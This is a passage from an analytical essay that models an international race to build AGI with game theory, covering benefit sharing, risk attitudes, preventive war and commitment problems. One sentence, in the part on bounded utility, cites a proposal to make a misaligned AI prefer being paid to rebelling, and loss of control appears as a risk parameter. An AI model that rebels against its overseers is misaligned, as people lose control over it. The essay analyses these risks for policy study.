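In the worked example without interim returns, this holds with no transfer for any y above 0.44. A country that cheats gains an advantage for only one round but makes the shared cost certain. A transfer is still useful when AGI may be very close. At y = 0.3, the countries need a transfer of about 9.

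As y approaches 1, the result depends almost entirely on whether R exceeds G. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is stable in the long run if it does. However, two countries racing ahead might well earn more from AI each year than two cautious ones. With R = 2, F = 4, G = 3 and y = 0.9, restraint again needs a transfer above 42.5, whereas with G = 1 it needs none. Oddly for a model of a race, y is also the same at both paces, so accelerating never brings AGI sooner.

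### When waiting prevents nothing

A larger shared cost can make restraint possible in the RAND model but not in Tan's, where both countries are already about to deploy. Let V be the value of the AI, π the probability that it is safe, and I the cost of deploying it. The expected damage to each country, M, is the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe. If the loser's share is s, the country that deploys first gets (1 − s)πV − M − I and the other gets sπV − M. M cancels, which leaves the same condition for deploying first as in the Pigouvian matchmaker model:

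V > I/((1 − 2s)π).

Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8 and each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, so M is 20. With no sharing, a country prefers to deploy first once the AI is worth 12.5, although it expects a loss unless the AI is worth at least 37.5. The two countries together benefit from deployment only if the AI is worth more than 62.5. If each country would lose 200 instead, they still deploy at 12.5, but the other two thresholds rise to 62.5 and 112.5, so countries knowingly deploy at a loss over a wider range of values.

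A share raises the first threshold. Under Tan's formula, the share needed to raise that threshold to the joint optimum is M/(I + 2M), which is 0.4 in this example and 0.44 if the loss from the catastrophe is 200. The required share is always below one half, so an equal split that both sides trust is always enough. Tan's alternative is to make the deploying country post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys an unsafe AI. The collateral would have to be twice what each country would lose in the catastrophe to have the same effect, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe.

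The damage cancels out because a country that waits expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway. Suppose instead that the rival will also hold back with probability b, in which case nothing happens and both countries get 0. Without sharing, the threshold becomes (I + bM)/π, which is 25 when b is one half and 37.5 when b is 1. The size of the disaster therefore matters whenever a country thinks its restraint might prevent it.

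The two models also differ on how a limited AI disaster would affect the race. Tan argues that such a warning would not slow the race because it would leave the winner's advantage intact. In the RAND example, an accident that convinced both countries that c was 20 instead of 10 would make restraint an equilibrium without any transfer.

Sharing is much less effective if each country believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan shows that this belief increases the benefit of going first by the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. If a country puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the benefit rises by 10. That offsets everything the country would lose by deploying, so it would deploy at any positive value of V, even with an equal split. Sharing safety methods might do more good in this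 case than sharing money.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* derives a similar trap, in which firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the countries will certainly build AGI. A 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets both decline to build it, in which case nothing happens and each gets 0. Winning with a safe AI is worth W, losing to one is worth −W, and if the winner loses control of its AI, both sides lose U. With a probability q of losing control, building alone is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W exceeds qU, or

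q < W/(W + U).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this level and a coordination game above it. The crossover is at 10 per cent if losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is a reply to the claim that an agreement would make sense only if the probability of doom were far above 50 per cent. Under this formula, the crossover is above 50 per cent only if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing control. One commenter thought it might, since the winner could gain control over a vast future. The essay's title is too categorical, because the type of game depends on what leaders believe about q and how they compare the two outcomes.

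Sharing changes the crossover only by reducing what the winner keeps. How bad it is to lose has no effect, because a country that builds alone is sure to win. If U is 9 times W and the winner hands over half of W, the crossover falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. Help that takes nothing from the winner, such as a copy of software, would leave the crossover unchanged but make mutual restraint less risky, because a country that held back while its rival built would lose less.

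In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also classify the race as a problem of trust. They argue that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race, especially the belief that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, also imply a greater danger of great-power war and loss of control. In RAND's terms, anything that makes A very large probably makes c large too. Abraham and colleagues treat A and c as independent, but acknowledge that a link between them could change the countries' choices.

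*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND analysis by Root (2026), is more pessimistic. In its model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium of the one-shot game is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries. The finding on repeated play conflicts with the grim-trigger result. That result requires a cheated country to be able to punish the cheater in the next round, which a breakthrough weapon could prevent.

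A share would give each country a stake in the gains that sabotage destroys. If an act of sabotage reduces the rival's gains by 10 and benefits the saboteur by 3, it stops being worthwhile once the saboteur is sure of receiving more than 30 per cent of the rival's gains. The share would have to cover the gains that sabotage threatens now, as well as the final prize.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets either firm change speed at any moment. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond a steadily rising safety threshold. Low risk leads to endless racing and high risk rules it out, while in a middle range both racing and restraint are equilibria. A firm left alone in the lead can reduce the danger by pausing, so its rival can stop without assuming that the leader will continue. By contrast, Tan's model treats the rival's deployment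 as certain, and in the one-shot RAND game neither country can react to the other.

Fudenberg and Koh do not model sharing, but their profit formula suggests its effect. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.3 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.1. If two equally advanced firms split their combined profits evenly, the benefit of pulling ahead would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, while the benefit of advancing together would stay at 0.2. Sharing would therefore make it less tempting to break an agreement to slow down, but would not make firms more willing to slow down together.

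*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. In its main scenario, three racing labs complete the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. An equal and fully credible split of the prize, which removes only the contest, would achieve more than 90 per cent of that reduction, or 69 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. The rest of the danger arises because each lab bears only part of the risk that its speed creates, and splitting the prize does not change that. If a policy fixed this second problem first, ending the contest would add less. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference when the full-speed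 risk is 75 per cent and 44 per cent when it is 25 per cent. These estimates probably overstate the benefit of sharing, because the paper assumes how fast the labs race and then attributes to the contest whatever speed the other motives cannot explain.

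## Concave, linear and rank-based utility over resources

If the leader is certain to deliver the promised share, a state that joins a shared project instead of racing trades a gamble between the whole prize and nothing for a guaranteed part of the prize. The share needed to make joining worthwhile depends on how much the state values partial amounts, because half of the prize may be worth more or less than half as much to it as the whole.

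A utility function assigns a value to each amount of resources. It is linear if every extra unit adds the same value, concave if each extra unit adds less than the one before, and convex if each adds more. A state with linear utility is risk-neutral. A state with concave utility is risk-averse and will accept a guaranteed amount smaller than a gamble's average payoff instead of gambling, while one with convex utility prefers the gamble to a guaranteed amount equal to that average.

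### The smallest share a state will accept

Suppose that a share s has utility s^a, so the whole prize is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. The exponent a is below 1 for concave utility and above 1 for convex utility. If the loser gets nothing and there is no risk of disaster, racing has an expected utility of p. A sure share is at least as good when s^a ≥ p, which means

s ≥ p^(1/a).

The right-hand side is the certainty equivalent of the race, the guaranteed amount that the state values as much as the gamble. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the leader's minimum.

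| Utility of a share s | Each side's minimum at even odds | Follower's minimum if p = 0.3 | Leader's minimum if p = 0.3 | Left to bargain over if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (a = 2) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.84 | −0.38 |
| Linear (a = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

With linear utility, two equal rivals each need half of the prize to prefer a deal to racing. Those shares use up the whole prize, so even slight doubt about delivery is enough to prevent a deal. With square-root utility, each would accept a quarter, which leaves half of the prize to bargain over. With squared utility, each needs 0.71 of the prize, so no split can satisfy both unless racing itself causes large losses. For example, if racing carried a disaster risk of D and joining a deal carried none, each would need √(0.5(1 − D)) of the prize, and an even split would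 satisfy both only if D were at least one half.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example of an agent with convex utility. The agent wants to build one enormous happy brain and believes the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the available matter would give it only a quarter of the value, so it prefers an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Two of them would do better to toss a coin for all the matter than to race for it, since the odds would be the same and the danger lower. But the loser would then have a strong incentive to resume racing.

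Only one side has to be risk-averse for a deal to be possible. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where both sides gain because a loss that would badly hurt the customer matters little to the company. In the table, a follower with square-root utility needs at least 0.09 and a leader with linear utility needs at least 0.70, which leaves 0.21 to divide between them. If the leader were risk-seeking, with squared utility, 0.07 would still be left.

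If racing and striking both end in total victory or total defeat, however, concave utility makes a state easier to buy off but no less willing to attack. A strike changes the odds of getting everything, which has a utility of 1 whatever the exponent. A risk-averse state is therefore just as likely to prefer striking to racing, as long as the attack reduces its payoff by the same fraction of that utility.

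### Logarithmic and bounded utility

With logarithmic utility, doubling a state's resources adds the same utility however much it already has. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to the United States and China, in an example where the winner of the race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. At even odds, racing is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal that gives it only 1 per cent of the total is as good as racing. If the follower has a 30 per cent chance of winning, it needs about 0.16 per cent and the leader about 6.3 per cent. Both sides prefer an even split to racing unless one has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning.

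These tiny minimum shares depend as much on how little the loser is assumed to get as on logarithmic utility. If the loser gets a fraction L of the prize, the minimum share is L^(1 − p). At even odds, the minimum share is 1 per cent when L is 0.0001, as in Forethought's example, but 10 per cent when L is 0.01 and 32 per cent when L is 0.1.

Under logarithmic utility, waiting also reduces what the two sides can gain from a deal. At even odds, the minimum shares they would accept leave 98 per cent of the resources to bargain over. When one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, they leave 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent they leave 9 per cent. So if the odds are even today and will be 90 to 10 in one side's favour next year, waiting destroys more than a third of the potential gains. Forethought shows that if both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally, delay never increases the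 expected surplus, whatever the starting odds. If they would always split the surplus in the same proportions, the weaker side wants to settle early and the stronger side has a reason to hold out, but the weaker side can offer the stronger side extra to settle now and still be better off than if it waited.

A bounded utility function has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how quickly they are satisfied, so that a misaligned AI would prefer being paid to rebelling. The same arithmetic applies to a state. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar and the state has an even chance of winning everything. If the promise of payment is certain to be kept, about $69 is enough to make the state accept a deal, however large the prize. If the promise has only a 51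 per cent chance of being kept, the payment has to be about $394. At 50 per cent no payment is enough, because even unlimited wealth has a utility of only 1. An easily satisfied state will therefore accept a small share only if the promise is reliable enough. When losing is worth nothing, no utility function makes a deal acceptable once h, the chance that the promise is kept, falls below p, the chance of winning.

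### When losing means ruin

Defeat could also be worse than getting nothing. A government that expects the winner to conquer or overthrow it might give defeat a payoff below 0, which is the payoff for a catastrophe that destroys both sides.

Take a follower with a 0.3 chance of winning. A strike would cost it 0.1 and has an even chance of succeeding, in which case the follower's chance of winning rises to 0.6. Ignoring disaster risk, its two alternatives to a deal have these values:

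| Loser's payoff (L) | Value of racing | Value of striking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| −1 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

As L falls, racing loses value faster than striking, and striking becomes the better option once L is below one third.

When a follower fears ruin, the share it needs in order to join depends heavily on how reliable it thinks the leader's promise is. When L is −1, the follower would join without any share of the prize if it thought the leader's guarantee to leave it alone was at least 80 per cent likely to hold. At 50 per cent it would also need a share of 0.6, and below 40 per cent even the whole prize would not be enough. For a state in this position, a believable security guarantee could matter more than money.

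By contrast, an agreement can be harder to keep when losing is less bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI, which could make defection more tempting. Suppose cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and catastrophe is worth 0. A race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the first state to defect has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If losing is worth 0, defecting is worth 0.945, which is less than cooperating. If losing is worth 0.3, defecting is worth about 1.03 and the agreement fails.

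### Valuing the lead

Some governments may care less about how much they have than about how much more they have than a rival. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that it limits cooperation because today's partner could be tomorrow's enemy. Grieco wrote a state's utility as its own payoff minus a penalty proportional to the rival's lead. With r for the size of the penalty, a state with a share s of a fixed prize has a utility of

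s − r((1 − s) − s) = (1 + 2r)s − r.

This is linear in s, so in a race without disaster risk the minimum share is still p, the same as for a state that ignores its rival. But when joining prevents a disaster, caring about the lead narrows the bargaining range. If a race has a disaster risk of D and a joint project has none, the range has a width of D/(1 + 2r). With D = 0.2, the width is 0.2 for states that don't care about the lead (r = 0), 0.07 when r is 1 and 0.02 when r is 5.

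When states care only about their lead over each other, sharing cannot make both better off, however dangerous the race, because whatever one side gains the other loses. The risk of catastrophe raises the share the follower would demand to stop racing, because a catastrophe would leave both states with nothing and therefore level, which is better for the follower than losing. With p = 0.3 and D = 0.2, the follower would demand a share of 0.34, and the leader would offer at most 0.34.

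Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains seriously obstruct cooperation only between two states that care about little else, and that the effect weakens quickly as more states take part. This is less reassuring for AI than for trade, because a race between the United States and China is close to the two-state case. In Robert Powell's model, published the same year, states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could later use them in a war worth fighting. If the losses from war would outweigh the benefits, states can cooperate even when one of them gains more. On this view, r depends partly on what the leader shares, since a rival's new medicines are less of a threat than its new data centres.

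A deal is also possible between states that care about who leads, if they dread falling behind more than they enjoy being ahead. Two equal rivals of this kind would both prefer guaranteed parity to an even chance of dominating or being dominated. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows for such states. It sets the value of cooperating at 1, and winning is worth little more than that to states mostly content with their current holdings and relative position. If states value resources linearly, winning is worth between 2 and 10, depending on how much they would hold under cooperation.

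The analysis assumes that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as sharing the benefits. For two equal rivals, this means utility rises with resources to the power of about 0.58, close to a square root. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, an agreement is then stable as long as the first state to defect has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. That limit drops to 56 per cent if winning is worth twice as much as sharing, and to 11 per cent if it is worth ten times as much. Since the first to defect would normally have at least an even chance of winning, the optimistic conclusion depends heavily on the assumed value of 1.5, which is little more than a guess.

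### Do human goals run out?

The main argument for concave utility is that most human goals need only a tiny part of what advanced AI could provide. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, imagines two parties that each start with half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent, the other's holdings fall from 0.5 to 0.15 times the original total. But if the total grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the other's holdings rise to 100 times the original total. Drexler calls the region in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

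Under logarithmic utility, going from 50 to 90 per cent of the total adds the same utility whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold, so the logarithm alone does not remove the incentive to grab more. Growth does increase how much a party can lose by trying. Suppose that a failed grab leaves it with only what it had before the growth. After growth of 50 per cent, the grab is worth attempting unless its chance of failure is above 59 per cent. After thousandfold growth, an 8 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter it. Drexler's conclusion therefore requires leaders to foresee the expansion and to believe that they could lose their share of it in a fight.

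A later article by Drexler, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, suggests that a logarithm may understate how fast goals saturate. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about doubling a $100 million windfall, but a logarithmic utility function assigns the same gain to both. The article concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and it relies on Powell's condition that states can defend themselves against better-endowed rivals. If that condition fails, a rival's huge share threatens even a government whose own material wants are satisfied.

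Tomasik credits Carl Shulman with observing that risk aversion encourages cooperation. For instance, an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of themselves gains almost nothing more from owning the galaxy, so they care about the probability that a deal goes through. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom similarly argues for collaboration because the resources at stake are so vast that a small fraction could satisfy most human wishes.

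Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to expect the opposite. As people become richer, they satisfy the wants that saturate quickly and spend additional wealth on those that saturate slowly, so great wealth could make their preferences more linear. Slow-saturating wants can be altruistic. In an ethics that adds up everyone's welfare, twice the resources can support twice as many good lives and are worth twice as much. Slow-saturating wants can also be selfish or competitive, such as wanting more years of bliss, or more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Forethought points out that billionaires hold about $16 trillion and could spend some $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, yet give away only about $50 billion. This is weak evidence about states, but it suggests that rich people rarely run out of things to want for themselves.

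### Trade between value systems

Parties with linear utility can still gain from a deal if they want different things. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first AGI. Each side has an even chance of winning a prize it values at 100, so the race is worth 50 to each. If they agree to remove the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least and keep the species they love most, each side might get 60 for certain. Forethought describes a more lopsided bargain, in which people with ordinary ideas of a good life keep the Milky Way and those who want to maximise total welfare take all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups get nearly everything they want because the first is easy to satisfy.

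Two parties with linear values have less to gain from trading with each other, particularly if they care about the same things. Forethought gives the example of two worshippers who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship. Each might get a better deal from an environmentalist. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) adds that trade between two parties with equal resources can at most double what each gets, even if they find a use of those resources that is almost perfect for both.

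Larger gains are possible when many parties share a minor goal. If a million people each value a common good a thousandth as much as their private projects, each becomes a thousand times better off when they all spend on the common good instead. Two rival states may not gain from spending everything on a shared goal, because each gets more than it could expect from a race at even odds only if it values the shared goal more than half as much as its own.

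The curvature of the utility function matters most when one partner has little to offer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) models cooperation between distant agents that cannot communicate, a setting far removed from an arms race but useful for comparing utility functions. Under its formulas, two equally common value systems each gain 41 per cent with square-root utility, and 93 per cent with logarithmic utility and a billion units of resources. If each expects only a tenth of the other agents to hold the other set of values, the gains fall to 0.6 and 9 per cent.

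### Whose utility counts

A state has no single utility function, and the people who decide whether it races may value the prize differently from the people they govern. For ordinary citizens, even a few per cent of an enormous prize could transform living standards, so their utility is probably very concave. A ruling party that would lose power after a defeat faces a much lower L than its citizens, so it has more reason to strike. Military planners may care mainly about the lead. Drexler hopes for policies acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. Finding such policies is much harder than finding one certainty equivalent per country.

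If several groups can each block a deal, the state's minimum share is the highest of their minimums. Suppose the citizens of two equal rivals have square-root utility and would settle for 0.25 of the prize, but either leader would lose office by accepting less than 0.4. An even split would still be acceptable to everyone. If each leader needed 0.55, no deal would be possible, even though both populations would be better off with one.

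The people who sign an agreement may also not be the ones who later decide whether to keep it, and those who are may have different preferences by then. Forethought notes that bargainers who are easily satisfied today could have linear preferences once they are very rich. A leader happy to give up half of the prize before the race might therefore want all of it after winning.

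## Power shifts, preventive war and promises that cannot be kept

A follower that expects the leader to break its promise after winning may attack while it is still strong enough. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the expectation of decline does not by itself explain preventive war. Because war is costly, both sides would do better to agree in advance on the division they expect it to produce. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning it all in a war, and the war would cost each of them $20. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. If the odds change to 80 to 20, war is worth $60 to the stronger state and nothing to the weaker one, and they can still agree on a split that gives the stronger state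 between $60 and $100. A rising state would gain by offering an acceptable split while it is weak, so if war occurs, something must have prevented it from offering enough.

Hidden information about strength and resolve can prevent a peaceful deal. So can a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), attributes even disputes over indivisible prizes to commitment problems. If only one of two states can control something, they could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction, but they would need a way to make the loser accept the result.

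### What a stronger state can still promise

In Powell's model, two states divide a stake that yields 1 in every period. With a discount factor of δ, the stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today. Either state can start a war in any period. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the stream, and the winner gets the rest. In an AI race, the leader is the rising state and the follower is the declining one, even if its economy is growing.

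Let v be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and v′ its chance from the next period onwards. By fighting now, the declining state can expect

M₂ = (1 − v)(1 − d)B.

To prevent an attack, the rising state has to offer at least that much. It can hand over everything the stake yields in the current period, which is worth 1, and it can promise part of what comes later. But from the next period it will be able to get M₁′ = v′(1 − d)B by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The declining state can therefore count on at most B − M₁′ from then on, and the best credible offer is worth 1 + δ(B − M₁′) today. The declining state attacks if

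M₂ > 1 + δ(B − M₁′).

Write M₁ for what the rising state could get by fighting now. Because 1 + δB equals B, subtracting M₁ from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's condition:

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value the two states would save by not fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus.

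Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, war destroys 20 per cent of the stream, and the rising state's chance of victory is about to go from 0.4 to 0.9. The stream is worth 10, so fighting now gives the declining state 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8. After the shift, the rising state could take 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the stream by force, so it can credibly promise the declining state only 28 per cent. Its best offer is everything in the current period and 28 per cent from then on, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52. This is less than 4.8, so the declining state attacks. Powell's condition for war is met because the shift, 3.28, exceeds the surplus, 2.

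Both states would do better under a binding deal than in the war. If the rising state could guarantee its rival 4.8, it would keep 5.2, whereas it expects only 3.2 from the war. Threats of later punishment cannot raise the 28 per cent limit, because the rising state can get its 72 per cent whatever its rival does.

Even 28 per cent is optimistic. Once power has shifted, the declining state could get only 8 per cent by fighting, so a rising state that dictated the terms could offer it no more than that.

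### Shares that the leader cannot withdraw

Now suppose the rising state can give away a share that it cannot take back. If it also gives the declining state the whole yield of the first period, a permanent share s of all later yields prevents the attack when 1 + 9s is at least 4.8, so s must be at least about 42 per cent. The share must be at least 48 per cent if it is the same in every period, and 53 per cent if the declining state gets nothing until after the shift.

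An unreliable lock raises these figures. If the lock has an even chance of failing, and failure would leave the declining state with 8 per cent, the promised share must be about 76 per cent instead of 42 per cent. The calculation is the same as in the conditions for a deal, with h = 0.5 and L = 0.08.

Shared ownership helps only if it raises the share that the leader can credibly promise. In this example, a half share in an AI company is worth no more than 28 per cent of the stream if the leader can later seize the company in a war that destroys only 20 per cent of the stream. Ownership helps more when it includes control over something the leader needs. If partners held switches that could disable the data centres, for example, a seizure might destroy 40 per cent of the stream. The leader could then get only 54 per cent by force, so it could credibly promise 46 per cent, which is enough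 to prevent the attack.

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of attacking now | Best credible offer | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 3.52 | Yes |
| Later seizure destroys 40 per cent | 4.80 | 5.14 | No |
| Rising state's later chance of victory is 0.7 | 4.80 | 4.96 | No |
| War destroys 30 per cent, now or later | 4.20 | 4.33 | No |
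| Stream doubles after the first period, but only without a war now | 4.80 | 6.04 | No |
| Stream doubles after the first period, war or no war | 9.12 | 6.04 | Yes |

The last two rows matter most for benefit sharing. Enormous gains from AI can make even a small credible share attractive, but only if an attack would forfeit those gains. If the attacker could win the war and then build the same AI itself, larger gains also make fighting more valuable. A leader that offers future gains in exchange for peace therefore has to convince its rival that those gains depend on the shared project.

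### Patience and the cost of war

Greater patience can lead to war here, although it usually makes cooperation easier, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The rising state can hand over the whole yield only in the current period, and a patient rival gives that period little weight compared with all later periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, the declining state in the example would get 0.96 by fighting and up to 1.28 from an offer, so it would not attack. It attacks once the discount factor exceeds about 0.72. At 0.99, fighting is worth 48 and the best offer is worth less than 29.

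The discount factor also depends on how long a period lasts. If the leader's advantage will arrive within a month, the leader can hand over only a month's yield first, as if its rival were very patient. Knowing about a sudden jump years in advance doesn't help, because the declining state faces the same choice on the eve of the jump. A gradual rise is safer. If the chance of victory climbed from 0.4 to 0.9 in four equal yearly steps, the rising state could give up the whole yield for four years and 28 per cent of it afterwards. That offer would be worth 5.28 to the declining state at the start, and attacking during the rise would never leave it better off.

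Under Powell's condition, very patient states go to war if one side's chance of victory would otherwise rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20 per cent of the stake, the threshold is 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, even a change from certain defeat to certain victory is not enough to cause war. This should discourage war between nuclear powers, since a full-scale war would destroy far more than half, but an attacker may expect a limited strike to stay limited. It then weights the losses from full-scale war by the chance of escalation. If a strike destroys 5 per cent of the stake and has a 10 per cent chance of leading to total destruction, the expected loss is under 15 per cent.

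*Superintelligence* and similar warnings may also fail to persuade governments that such a shift is coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. It also suggests that cyberattacks are unlikely to stop a rival's project. However, it argues that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In the model's terms, governments would expect only a small shift in power until such evidence suddenly led them to expect a large one.

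Powell also shows how the same problem can arise within a country. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the stake. Acting as a single player, it would accept any share above 40 per cent, and its rival would concede up to 60. But suppose the ruling faction must give its domestic opponents a tenth of whatever the state gets, and would receive only that tenth itself if it lost power. If it had a 90 per cent chance of staying in power after a victory but only an even chance after a peaceful deal, it would demand about 66 per cent, more than the rival would concede. The opponents would gain from peace and could offer to compensate the faction, but it has no reason to trust them to keep that promise once they are in power.

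War can become attractive without any shift in power if keeping the peace is expensive enough. A state that holds half of the stake but must spend 15 per cent of the stake on deterrence keeps 35 per cent. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake and victory would remove the need to spend on deterrence, an even chance of winning is worth 40 per cent. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. An AI race with no clear end could create a similar burden. Sharing the benefits would reduce that burden only if it let both sides spend less on competing.

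### Bargaining over power itself

So far the rising state has offered part of the stake while its power grows unchecked. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it would not offer to limit its power instead. In the example, if the rising state kept its later chance of victory at or below 0.72, it could make an offer the other state would accept. It would give up some later bargaining strength but still do better than in a war.

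Chadefaux adds this possibility to a two-period model in which states divide both territory and military resources. If the resources are perfectly divisible and affect only the chance of victory, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state makes its promise credible by giving up the means to break it. For AI, this could mean halting a training run, moving chips to the rival's territory or giving the rival a copy of the model. Unlike a payment, these measures directly affect what the leader can do later.

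The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of Chadefaux's historical examples. The United States had been building a fleet that would overtake Britain's, and the agreement involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Another is the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed two industries essential for war under a common authority so that Germany could grow without alarming France. These cases show that states do negotiate over power, but they are weak evidence that doing so prevented wars. Chadefaux argues that many successful bargains are invisible because states hold back before a crisis starts, which also makes the claim hard to test.

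The peaceful result holds only if power can be separated from its benefits. Computing power can be used to cure diseases, raise incomes and design weapons, so a leader that gives up enough of it to reassure a rival may lose much of what it wanted from AI. Chadefaux finds that when the same resource provides both power and benefits, war can occur if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The declining state demands large concessions now to protect its later position, and the impatient rising state refuses. If autocracies are more patient than democracies, as is commonly assumed, the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. That resembles a race in which the United States leads China, although Chadefaux warns that it is hard to observe how much a state discounts the future.

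It might also be impossible to make concessions in small steps. A first nuclear weapon changes the balance of power all at once, and the first AI system that can automate weapons research might do the same. In such cases the rising state may have to choose between conceding too little to reassure its rival and conceding so much that it becomes the vulnerable side. Third countries and domestic opponents can make either choice worse for the rising state.

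*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) examines the opposite danger, that a state's concessions will strengthen a rival and lead to further demands. This need not cause war. If small transfers of territory change the odds of victory only slightly, the state making demands can always make one that the other would rather accept than fight over. Suppose each additional percentage point of territory adds a point to the chance of victory, the discount factor is 0.9, and war costs the conceding state as much as one period's yield from all the territory. The state making demands can then take one more percentage point per period. Starting from an even split, it would hold all the territory after 50 periods without a war.

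Peace in this model can therefore mean the slow elimination of one side. When extra resources add little to the chance of victory, concessions tend to lead to a stable balance, but when they add a lot, the state that starts with more tends to take nearly everything. A follower that accepts a small share because fighting is not worthwhile this year could end up accepting a smaller share each year after that.

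A state may, however, fight to prevent a sudden jump in a rival's power. It may refuse to concede a mountain pass, for example, if holding the pass would greatly improve the rival's chance of winning a war, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the advantage. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause war between sufficiently patient states, but Powell shows that this depends on treating war as a one-time cost, which becomes negligible over a long future. If war instead permanently destroys 20 per cent of the stake, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning can cause it. For AI, the amount of computing power that a leader shares could therefore matter less than whether it takes the follower past a threshold, such as being able to train its own leading model.

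### When the timing of the shift is uncertain

Nobody knows when a rival will make a breakthrough, if it makes one at all. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model states that may acquire a new military technology at a random time. Suppose one state already has it. Let a be that state's chance of winning a war while it alone has the technology, b its chance once both have it, and c the cost of war to each side per period. The rival acquires the technology with probability λ in each period. In this case, their condition for war becomes

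λ × [δ/(1 − δ)] × (a − b − 2c) > 1 − a + c.

The left side grows with the likelihood, size and duration of the expected loss. The right side is how much more the holder would get each period if it received the whole stake peacefully, which is the most its rival can offer, than if it fought. With a discount factor of 0.9, a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, war occurs if the rival's chance of success per period is above about 11 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. If a − b is no larger than the total cost of war, which is 0.2 here, even an imminent breakthrough does not cause war.

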